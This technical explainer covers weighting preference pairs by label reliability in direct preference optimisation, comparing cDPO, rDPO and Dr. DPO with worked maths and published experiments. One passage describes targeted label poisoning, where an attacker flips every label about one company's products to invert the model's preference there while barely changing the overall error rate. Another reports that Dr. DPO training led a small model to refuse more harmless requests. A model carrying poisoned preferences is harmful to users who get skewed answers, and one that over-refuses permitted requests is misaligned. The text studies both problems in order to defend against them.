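# Weighting preference pairs by label reliability in direct preference optimisation

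## How does direct preference optimisation learn from a pair, and what does a weight change?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model so that its responses come closer to what people prefer. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip both steps and train the language model directly on the pairs. Many well-known models have since been trained with DPO or a variant of it, including Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 (Lambert, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

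The labels come from paid annotators, from users or, in most of the popular datasets that Lambert describes, from a strong language model that judges other models' outputs. All of these judges make mistakes. For example, an annotator may misread the prompt, or the interface may force a choice between two equally good answers. Standard DPO still counts every pair the same. The natural remedy is to multiply each pair's contribution to training by a weight.

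Either label reliability or an engagement measure could serve as a weight, since the calculation requires only a positive number for each pair. Label reliability is the probability that a recorded label matches the preference it is meant to record. If an annotator who compares summaries for accuracy picks the more accurate one nine times in ten, her labels have a reliability of 0.9. An engagement measure, such as the 400 upvotes an answer collects on a forum, records how much people react to or use a response. In some circumstances, the weight has very little effect on the trained model.

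### From a preference to a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. It supposes that each response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives even odds. A gap of 2 gives A an 88% chance.

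RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average score while staying close to where it started. The starting model, frozen, is the reference policy, written π₀ here, and π is the model in training. A constant β sets the price of moving away from π₀. For any given scores this problem has an exact solution, in which the best model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring responses:

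π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a normalising constant, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the margin:

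m = β [ log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) ]

In words, the margin is β times the difference, between the two responses, in log-probability gained over the reference policy. It is positive when the model agrees with the label. The Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label is then σ(m), and the DPO loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(m)

At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training has since raised the winner's log-probability by 12 and lowered the loser's by 8, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is 0.13. With β = 0.5, a total shift of only 4 in log-probability would have given the same margin, and in this sense a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The margin depends only on the difference between the two changes, and Lambert notes that in practice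 DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the loser's by more.

### The weight that is already there

Lambert's remark that DPO treats pairs equally is true of the loss. It is not true of the gradient, the quantity that actually moves the parameters. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so each training step moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

σ(−m) · β · [ direction that raises log π(winner) − direction that raises log π(loser) ]

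The factor σ(−m) is 0.88 at m = −2, where the model clearly contradicts the label, and 0.12 at m = +2. The contradicted pair's gradient is therefore about seven times as large, before accounting for any differences in the bracketed term.

The factor is mostly helpful because it concentrates training on what the model has yet to learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without it can make the language model degenerate. But a large negative margin may mean either that the pair is hard and the model is wrong, or that the label is flipped and marks the worse response as better. The factor is the same in both cases. Unweighted DPO therefore pushes hardest on the pairs most likely to be mislabelled, assuming the model is moderately competent.

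The factor σ(−m) can become heavily concentrated in a small share of pairs within an ordinary training run. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up this factor for each of 1,000 pairs over training. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the top tenth of pairs held 11 to 12% of the total after the first epoch (one pass through the data), barely more than the 10% an even split would give. After the third epoch, they held 44% in one model and 52% in the other. These totals don't show how many of the pairs in the top tenth were hard and how many were mislabelled.

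A weight w multiplies the loss, so the factor becomes w · σ(−m). Because σ(−m) is larger when m is negative, a pair can keep a large factor even at a low weight. A suspicious pair at m = −2 with a weight of 0.3 still has a factor of 0.26, more than double that of a full-weight pair at m = +2. The two factors would be equal if the suspicious pair's weight were about 0.14.

That describes a single training step. The weights' effect at the end of training depends on what else constrains the margin, and three small cases cover most of the possibilities.

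### One pair, many judges

Suppose many people judge the same pair of responses, A and B, and a share p of them prefers A. Let m now stand for the margin in favour of A. The average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

and its slope is σ(m) − p. The slope is zero when σ(m) = p, that is, when m = log(p/(1 − p)), a quantity that statisticians call logit(p). So the model ends up reproducing the vote. If 60% prefer A, the fitted probability is 0.60 and the margin is 0.41.

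Multiplying the whole expression by a weight w, the same for both kinds of vote, changes the slope to w(σ(m) − p), which is zero in the same place. The weight therefore doesn't change the optimum for a pair taken by itself. If everyone would prefer A on reflection but a fifth of the votes are mistakes, p is 0.8, and the fitted probability is 0.8 whatever the common weight. Correcting for the mistakes requires using the error rate, as a method called rDPO does.

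Things change if the weight depends on which way the vote went. Give each vote for A a weight of a and each vote for B a weight of b. The slope is zero when a · p · σ(−m) = b · (1 − p) · σ(m), and since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, this gives

m = logit(p) + log(a/b)

With p = 0.6, a = 3 and b = 1, the odds go from 1.5 to 4.5 and the fitted probability from 0.60 to 0.82. The model therefore learns a much stronger preference than the labels show.

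Whether that is a distortion or a correction depends on where the 3 came from. Something like it may be warranted if the people who chose A have a much better record of judging correctly. But if the designer weights every vote by the number of reactions the winning response has drawn, and A, the funnier answer, draws three times as many as B, the weighting adds log 3 to the margin whatever the voters thought about the question they were asked. The main formal reason for caution about engagement weights seems to be that they depend on which response won, so they tend to differ between the two possible labels of a pair.

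### Two pairs that conflict

In the second case, two different pairs depend on one shared parameter θ and pull it in opposite directions. One label favours a longer answer, say, and the other a shorter one, and θ governs length. The margins are θ and −θ. With equal weights the pulls cancel at θ = 0 and the model learns nothing. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3 the loss is

−0.9 log σ(θ) − 0.3 log σ(−θ)

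This has the same form as the weighted vote, so the minimum is at θ = log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.10. The model then assigns a probability of 0.75 to the first label and 0.25 to the second. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same answer.

People who weight data usually have in mind a model that cannot fit every example, so that the weights determine where it makes errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the textbook example of fitting a straight line to a curve. The line cannot pass through every point, so putting more weight on some points gives a different line. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved more generally for linear models that when the data contain conflicts the model cannot resolve, the weights determine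 a unique, finite solution and training converges to it.

A large language model is rarely so constrained. It has billions of parameters and the two prompts contain different words, so it can learn to give wordy answers to one and brief answers to the other.

### One label each, and room to fit them all

The third case is closest to most preference data. Each pair has a single label, and the model is flexible enough to fit every label, including the flipped ones.

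For one such pair on its own, the loss −w log σ(m) falls towards zero as m goes to infinity, whether w is 0.01, 1 or any other positive value. No finite m minimises the loss, so changing the weight cannot shift the optimum.

The weight changes how fast the margin grows. If units of time are chosen so that the margin m grows at the rate w · σ(−m), a margin that starts at zero satisfies m + e^m = 1 + wt at time t. A pair with a weight of 0.3 therefore follows the same path as a full-weight pair, at three-tenths of the speed.

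| Training time t | Margin at weight 1 | Margin at weight 0.3 | Ratio of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 8.00 | 0.87 |

Early in training, the ratio of the margins is close to the ratio of the weights. Later, the difference between the margins settles at about log(1/0.3) = 1.2 while both margins keep growing, so the difference becomes negligible relative to their size. By then the model assigns both labels a probability close to 1.

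Real pairs share parameters, which complicates the analysis but doesn't change its conclusion. Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier can separate its training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the same function as the DPO loss) drives the parameters towards the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for a given size of parameter change. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for why weights don't affect this direction. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the data point, and copying a point doesn't move the boundary whose distance to the nearest point is largest.

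Sasaki and Sato extended the theorem to DPO. If the model is approximated as linear around its starting point, DPO becomes logistic regression with one data point per pair. When all the pairs can be satisfied together, the update tends to the maximum-margin direction. Their analysis covers unweighted DPO, so the claim that positive weights leave this direction unchanged is a short inference from the work on classifiers. The linear approximation is less certain than that inference because, as they acknowledge, it is not guaranteed to hold throughout the training of a large model.

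Byrd and Lipton tested whether real networks behave this way. They studied importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a number, usually to make one sample stand in for a different population. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images for 1,000 epochs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave the same answer for a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. A majority vote over nine starting points raises the first figure somewhat.

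Two of their other results are directly relevant to DPO. They flipped 5% of the training labels in each class and found the same fading, because the network could still fit the data, errors included. They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas that model is usually trained for three or four. These experiments gave every example in a class the same weight, while reliability weights vary from pair to pair, but the theory doesn't depend on this difference.

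Later work has mostly explained the finding rather than overturned it. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear models on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t whatever the weights, which affect only the constant in the numerator. This rate is so slow that halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. They also found that convergence is faster when the weights are large on the examples with the smallest margins. Reliability weights will often be small on those examples, because pairs that the model contradicts are the most likely to look doubtful. The model then learns those pairs more slowly, which helps if the label is flipped but hurts if the pair is hard and correctly labelled.

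*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the result to sufficiently wide neural networks and to schemes that change the example weights during training. In its illustration, a linear model with 784 parameters, trained on six images of handwritten digits with a squared-error loss, reaches the same parameters with or without weighting.

Weighting helps early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two common in the data and two rare. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of this result, each distinction has its own learning time, and the weights rescale those times but don't change the end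 state. If preference pairs behave in the same way, giving a doubtful pair a low weight delays the model's learning from it. The weight then helps if training stops after the model has learned from the reliable pairs but before it has learned from the doubtful one.

### What keeps a weight's effect from fading

The simplest answer is to stop early, and most DPO runs are short. But three epochs, as in the experiments above on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, may be less early for models of that size than it would be for Byrd and Lipton's BERT. In Sasaki and Sato's runs on GPT-2, a model of a few hundred million parameters at most, the top tenth of pairs took 1,000 epochs to accumulate 40 to 44% of the total gradient factor. The larger models passed that level within three epochs. The datasets differed, so this is not a clean comparison of sizes, but it suggests that large models reach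 high margins on most pairs quickly and that weights matter most for a correspondingly short period. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a study of loss weighting in models too small to fit all their data, cites an earlier finding consistent with this, that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

A penalty on the size of the parameters also lets weights affect the result, because it gives the loss a finite minimum. If a single pair's margin equals one parameter θ and the penalty is 0.05θ², the optimum is θ = 1.63 at weight 1 and 0.88 at weight 0.3, however long training continues. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the effect of weighting in their networks, though they were not very happy with the remedy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not restore it. With a penalty, a weight's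 effect depends on the penalty's strength, which developers choose for other reasons, and they have no rule for relating the two. Xu and colleagues also caution that regularisation strong enough to make weights matter changes the margins, and so may not help on new data.

The coefficient β entered the derivation as a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and it limits how far the policy moves on a pair with a split vote. The optimum for such a pair is at m = logit(p), so the shift in log-probability is logit(p)/β, which is finite and smaller for larger β. For a pair with a single label, p is 1 and logit(p) is infinite, so the shift is infinite whatever the value of β.

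Unlike a small positive weight, a weight of exactly zero removes a pair from the dataset, which can change the maximum-margin direction. Byrd and Lipton found that removing some of a class's examples had a lasting effect on their networks' predictions, while weighting the loss did not. In the long run, reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 can therefore matter more than reducing it from 1 to 0.01.

Another option is to change the loss. Wang and colleagues attributed the problem to the logistic loss, which decays exponentially at large margins, and proposed losses that decay like a power of the margin instead. With a loss of 1/m, two separate pairs with weights of 1 and 0.3 keep their margins in the ratio of the cube roots of their weights, 1 to 0.67, however long training continues. On image classification, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. A developer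 could try such a loss in DPO, but the margin would lose its Bradley-Terry interpretation.

The cleanest theorems assume plain gradient descent, but much of deep learning uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam's final direction can depend on whether it processes the data all at once or one example at a time, and that in the second case the geometry of the limit depends on the data. A proof that weights cannot matter under gradient descent may therefore not fully apply to Adam. However, when Byrd and Lipton repeated their cats-and-dogs experiment with Adam, the effect of the weights still faded.

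### A weight is not a soft label

A soft label is a target probability between 0 and 1, used in place of a definite winner. For a target q the loss is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

which is the vote from the first case with q in the place of p. The optimum is at m = logit(q), a finite number. One can think of a soft label as two copies of the pair, one with the recorded label and weight q, the other with the label reversed and weight 1 − q. An ordinary weight never creates the second copy. That is why its effect can wash out with training while that of a soft label does not.

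*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same number in a third way. It gives each pair a reliability weight w, defined as the probability that the annotation transmits the true preference, with probability 1 − w that it transmits the opposite. The probability of seeing the recorded label is then wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the pair has no influence at any margin, and at w = 0 the label is fully reversed. Conservative DPO, an earlier method that smooths every label by the same amount, takes the average outside the logarithm, which amounts to using a soft label. Luo and colleagues point out that its loss is an upper bound on the exact one.

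The three differ in their push on the margin at a reliability of 0.75. A positive push moves the model towards the recorded label.

| Treatment | m = −5 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Loss multiplied by 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Reliability inside the likelihood, 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

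The multiplier scales the push down equally at every margin, so the pairs whose labels the model most contradicts still push hardest. The soft label behaves much like the multiplier at negative margins, but beyond m = log 3 it pushes the margin back down. In the last row, the push almost vanishes when the model strongly favours the rejected response, because the likelihood allows for flipped labels and a flip is then the better explanation. That is attractive if the model's confidence is deserved, but otherwise correct labels may have almost no effect.

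They also differ when a label is no better than a coin toss. A multiplier of ½ trains the model towards the recorded winner at half strength. A soft label of ½ trains it towards indifference between the two responses, which is right for a tie but wrong when we don't know which response is better. Luo and colleagues' weight of ½ does not change the model.

For the two conflicting pairs from earlier, the result depends on how the values 0.9 and 0.3 are used. As multipliers, they gave θ = log 3, a compromise in which the second label still lowers θ. Read as probabilities of being correct, they imply that the second label is more likely wrong than right, so it supports the first. Using them as soft labels puts the optimum at θ = log 4. If they are placed inside the likelihood instead, both pairs push θ upwards without limit.

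## How common are wrong labels, and is one overall error rate enough to correct for them?

Soft labels and reliabilities placed inside the likelihood both require an estimate of how likely each label is to be right. The easiest way to get one is to assume that every label in the dataset has the same chance, e, of being flipped, and to estimate that single flip rate. Whether one rate is good enough depends on the kinds of error in the labels, and annotators make several quite different kinds.

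### Where wrong labels come from

Some errors are random slips by an annotator who is tired or clicks the wrong button and would answer differently on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that even typical annotators often score similar prompts inconsistently. Slips favour neither response, so they tend to cancel out when enough people label the same pair. Labelling more pairs once each doesn't lower the error rate, because the new labels contain slips too. A larger dataset is also unlikely to remove human noise in general, according to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

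When two responses are equally good, neither choice is wrong, but without a tie button annotators must still pick one, so the label is random. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements rather than chatbot responses, let annotators declare ties. One never did, while another declared ties in 25.7% of comparisons. The annotators who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, so some of their ties probably hid real differences. A tie button therefore helps, but the number of declared ties isn't an accurate count of equal pairs.

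Systematic errors depend on what is in the responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several that are common in preference data: annotators take longer answers to be more helpful, they prefer fluent answers that are wrong, and their standards drift over time. If most annotators are biased towards long answers, asking five instead of one will only make the wrong label look more certain.

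The last source is deliberate corruption. An attacker has no reason to spread flipped labels evenly. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 500 concern one company's products. Flipping all 500 labels would add at most half a percentage point to the overall flip rate, which would probably go unnoticed. But the model would learn the opposite of what people prefer in responses about those products.

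### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers can't directly count the wrong labels in a large dataset, because that would require a second set of labels known to be right. Instead, they usually ask two people to judge the same pairs and measure how often the two agree.

*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, measured how often annotators agreed on 300 randomly chosen samples. The human annotators agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, above the 60 to 75% that the paper uses for comparison. Language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. They agreed with the humans close to 80% of the time in most cases, and 90.33% at most.

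It is tempting to convert such figures into error rates. If two annotators each err on 15% of pairs, independently of one another, they are both right 72.25% of the time and both wrong 2.25% of the time, so they agree on 74.5% of pairs. Running the calculation backwards, an agreement rate a implies

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 60% then implies a flip rate of 28%, 75% implies 15%, and 80% implies 11%. These are the best rough estimates that agreement data can give for ordinary human labels, but they rest on the assumption that all disagreement comes from independent mistakes.

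The same 74.5% would result if annotators made no mistakes but split 85% to 15% on every pair because their preferences differed. It would also result if 49% of pairs had an obvious winner that everyone picked and the rest were ties settled at random. These cases need different treatment. Mistakes call for a correction. Ties carry no information about which response is better, so a developer could drop them. Real differences of taste are not errors, and the model should arguably learn the split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this approach, using the share of annotators who chose each response as a soft label.

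Agreement can also overstate accuracy. Suppose two annotators are fooled by the same fluent but false answers on 20% of pairs, and each also slips at random on 5% of all pairs. They agree 90.5% of the time but are right only 77% of the time. So the high agreement among *TaP*'s language models could mean that they are accurate, or that they make the same mistakes. *TaP* takes the agreement between models and humans as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences. This is reasonable but limited evidence, because the humans may make some of the same mistakes.

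Researchers often report Cohen's kappa alongside raw agreement. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer, and 1 is perfect agreement. If the winner is equally likely to appear first or second, chance agreement is 50%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The correction matters much more when one answer dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a model should use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 pair comparisons, but kappa was 0.000. This would happen if one annotator gave the same answer all 200 times and the other gave it 199 times, which they could do without reading the responses. When the task was to name every acceptable reply, the annotators' answers matched exactly in only 62% of 400 situations.

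Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but it still counts as agreement any case where annotators make the same mistake.

### Conservative DPO puts a ceiling on every margin

Suppose a developer settles on a flip rate anyway. Write L(w,l) for the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded winner and loser, −log σ(m), and L(l,w) for the loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−m). A useful identity connects them:

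L(l,w) = L(w,l) + m

Conservative DPO (cDPO) gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − e:

(1 − e) L(w,l) + e L(l,w) = L(w,l) + e·m

So cDPO is ordinary DPO plus a charge of e for each unit of margin. As with any soft label, the optimum is at the logit of the target:

m = log((1 − e)/e)

At e = 0.2, the margin stops growing at log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, that is a shift of about 14 in the difference between the two log-probabilities. The margin stops growing at 2.20 when e = 0.1 and at 0.41 when e = 0.4.

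This limits the model's confidence in a flipped label, which can keep growing under ordinary DPO. But it limits confidence in correct labels equally, and cDPO does not undo the flips. In the earlier example, everyone truly prefers A but a fifth of the votes are flipped, so ordinary DPO gives A a probability of 0.80. The flips have already pulled that probability towards 0.5, and cDPO's smoothing pulls it further, to 0.68. This moves the model away from the true preference, when a correction for errors should move it closer.

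### Robust DPO undoes the flips on average

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that moves in the right direction. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss where cDPO adds it, and rescales the result:

loss = [ (1 − e) L(w,l) − e L(l,w) ] / (1 − 2e)

Its main property is that random flips leave it unchanged on average. To see this, suppose A is the response that a flawless record would show as the winner. With probability 1 − e the label is intact, and the top of the fraction is (1 − e) L(A,B) − e L(B,A). With probability e the label is flipped, and the top is (1 − e) L(B,A) − e L(A,B). Weighting each by its probability and adding gives

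(1 − e)² L(A,B) − e(1 − e) L(B,A) + e(1 − e) L(B,A) − e² L(A,B)

The two terms in L(B,A) cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²] L(A,B), which equals (1 − 2e) L(A,B). Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the clean loss, L(A,B).

The identity from the previous section shows what this does to an individual pair. The rDPO loss is

L(w,l) − [e/(1 − 2e)] · m

So cDPO penalises a larger margin, while rDPO rewards it. This makes every rDPO step towards the recorded label larger, even when the label is flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that intact labels outnumber flipped ones, so the larger steps still go the right way on average. In the example above, where everyone prefers A and 20% of votes are flipped, rDPO recovers the unanimous preference.

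The correction becomes noisy as e approaches one half, because the recorded labels then contain very little information and dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies the sampling error along with the signal. Flipping a single label changes that pair's loss by m/(1 − 2e), which is ten times the margin m at e = 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels.

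| Assumed flip rate e | Extra push per step, e/(1 − 2e) | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 24.5 | 2,500 times |

For comparison, the push in ordinary DPO is never more than 1.

An error in the assumed flip rate e also distorts the result more when the real rate is high. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer A. If the real flip rate is 10% and the developer assumes 15%, rDPO fits a preference of 73%, which is close enough. If the real rate is 40% and the developer assumes 45%, the same five-point error gives a fitted preference of 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

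A deeper difficulty is that the proof holds only on average over label errors, so the errors cancel only if the model learns from many pairs together. They don't cancel if each pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. The rDPO loss then has no minimum, and its push towards a flipped label never falls below e/(1 − 2e), whereas the push in ordinary DPO fades. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees assume bounded parameters, and for the simplest policies the error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to pairs. Large language models have far more parameters than any preference dataset has pairs. rDPO's benefit therefore seems to depend on what the model learns from one pair applying to others, and on training stopping before the model memorises individual labels.

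### Dr. DPO discounts the labels that the model finds unlikely

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to avoid estimating a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, borrows from distributionally robust optimisation. In its usual form, this technique considers every dataset that lies within some distance of the real one, and trains the model to do well on the least favourable. Wu and colleagues' set contains all the reweightings of the pairs that stay close to equal weights, where they measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The loss that comes out is

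−β′ log( average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

The implied weight on each pair is σ(m)^(1/β′) divided by its average, so a small β′ allows very unequal weights and a very large one gives ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimising against the worst case, but its formula is closer to the opposite. It selects the reweighting under which the recorded labels are most probable. Pairs that the model already fits gain weight and pairs that it contradicts lose weight, which is how the method guards against bad labels. In their toy example, an intact pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped one −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the intact pair gets a weight of about 2 and the flipped pair about 0. At the default β′ = 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. A true worst-case method would swap those two weights and train hardest on the flipped pair.

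At β′ = 1 it is easy to see why this helps. The loss is then −log of the average σ(m), so minimising it means maximising the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. Because σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), random flips at rate e change that average to

e + (1 − 2e) × (the average with clean labels)

If labels are flipped at random with probability e, the same model is optimal with or without the flips for any e below one half, so nobody has to know e. The weight also cancels the imbalance in the DPO gradient, so that pairs at m = −2 and m = +2 count equally.

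The drawback is that the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. The table shows the probability each method would eventually assign to A if many people judged one pair and 20% of their votes were flipped.

| Method | Everyone truly prefers A | 90% truly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| cDPO, e = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| rDPO, e = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

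Dr. DPO would also push the model to complete certainty about a preference that only 51% of labels support. That is fine when a question has a right answer, but it works poorly for questions of taste.

*DPO-PRO*, which introduces a later method, argues that distributionally robust versions of DPO are often too conservative and require too much computation. Neither criticism fits Dr. DPO very well, since its reweighting is optimistic and takes one extra line of code.

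### What happens when researchers flip the labels themselves

Researchers can test these methods by flipping a known share of a dataset's labels and training on the result. The most favourable test for rDPO is Chowdhury and colleagues' own. They had GPT-2 write film reviews, treated a sentiment classifier's scores as the ground truth and kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88 and cDPO did worse, at 0.83. rDPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. This is strong evidence that rDPO works when its assumptions hold, with labels flipped at random and a clear winner in each pair.

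In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators picked the safer of two responses. They randomly flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels in about 26,900 training pairs and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for one epoch with β = 0.1. The test set of 2,989 pairs kept its original labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the one annotators had chosen. A safety classifier, MD-Judge, measured how often the model gave an unsafe response to 798 distinct prompts. Their method, CompassDPO, partly reverses the labels that the model most contradicts and softly caps the largest losses.

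| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flipped | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues' win rates don't really support their conclusion that cDPO and rDPO slow the damage from flipped labels. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30%, the win rate fell by 2.4 points for DPO, 2.6 for cDPO, 3.6 for rDPO and 4.5 for Dr. DPO. DPO lost the least, but with no flips it had also gained the least over the model's win rate of 40.2 before any training. rDPO did hold up better on unsafe responses, which rose by 8 points, compared with 12 for DPO. At 30% flips, cDPO and rDPO beat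 DPO by about one point on win rate, and with 2,989 test pairs each figure has a sampling error of about 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs and don't state which flip rate they supplied to cDPO and rDPO.

Dr. DPO's lead is far too large to be chance, but it was already 13 points with no labels flipped, and it shrank to 11 points with 30% flipped. If the lead came from resisting the added flips, it should have grown. One possible explanation is that many of the original labels were already wrong. If 15% were wrong, for example, flipping 30% of all labels at random would bring the total to 36%.

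Another possibility is that Dr. DPO teaches the model to refuse more. Llama-3.2-3B, a different small model, refused more harmless but tricky requests when trained with Dr. DPO than with CompassDPO, and more with CompassDPO than with DPO. A judge asked which response is safer will tend to favour refusals. On that same model, Dr. DPO beat DPO by 10 points on safety but only 2.6 points when Liu and colleagues trained and judged for helpfulness.

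Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, again with Pythia-2.8B. They measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the annotators. With no added flips, DPO scored 63.6%, rDPO 64.4% and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO scored 55.2%, cDPO 55.3%, rDPO 57.1% and Dr. DPO 58.8%. This ordering matches the one Liu and colleagues found at high flip rates. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the model's responses with the chosen ones in the dataset. Dr. DPO's win rate in this comparison rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% with 40% of them flipped. Flipping that many labels is unlikely to improve a model, so differences of a few points in such win rates probably deserve little weight.

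Wu and colleagues also take Dr. DPO's lead on the original HH labels as a sign that those labels contain errors. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that rDPO with an assumed error rate of 0.1 beat DPO on HH. For Llama-2-7B, the gain in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% with rDPO and 45.8% with DPO. HH surely contains errors, but these results are weak evidence of how many. At e = 0.1, rDPO adds a constant push of 0.125 towards every recorded label, which could help a model that needed more training whether or not any label was wrong. In Liu and colleagues' runs without added flips on three larger models, rDPO beat DPO by 7 to 13 points, while cDPO trailed DPO by 1 to 10. One would expect this pattern if the strength of the push mattered more than the errors.

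### One rate cannot fit errors that depend on content

In all of these tests, the researchers flipped labels at random, and random flips are the only kind of error that a single rate describes correctly. None of the tests includes the errors that annotators are most likely to share.

Suppose instead that a dataset has two equal halves. In one half, simple factual questions, 5% of labels are flipped. In the other, where a long answer competes with a short one, 35% are. An audit of the whole dataset would find an overall rate of 20%. Suppose also that 90% of people truly prefer the better response in both halves. On the factual questions, 86% of the recorded votes favour it, and rDPO with e = 0.2 overcorrects, pushing the model towards complete certainty. In the other half 62% do, and the same correction gives only 70%. Both results miss the true 90%, even though the overall error rate is correct.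 cDPO has a similar problem, because its ceiling of 1.39 is too low for the factual labels and too high for the others.

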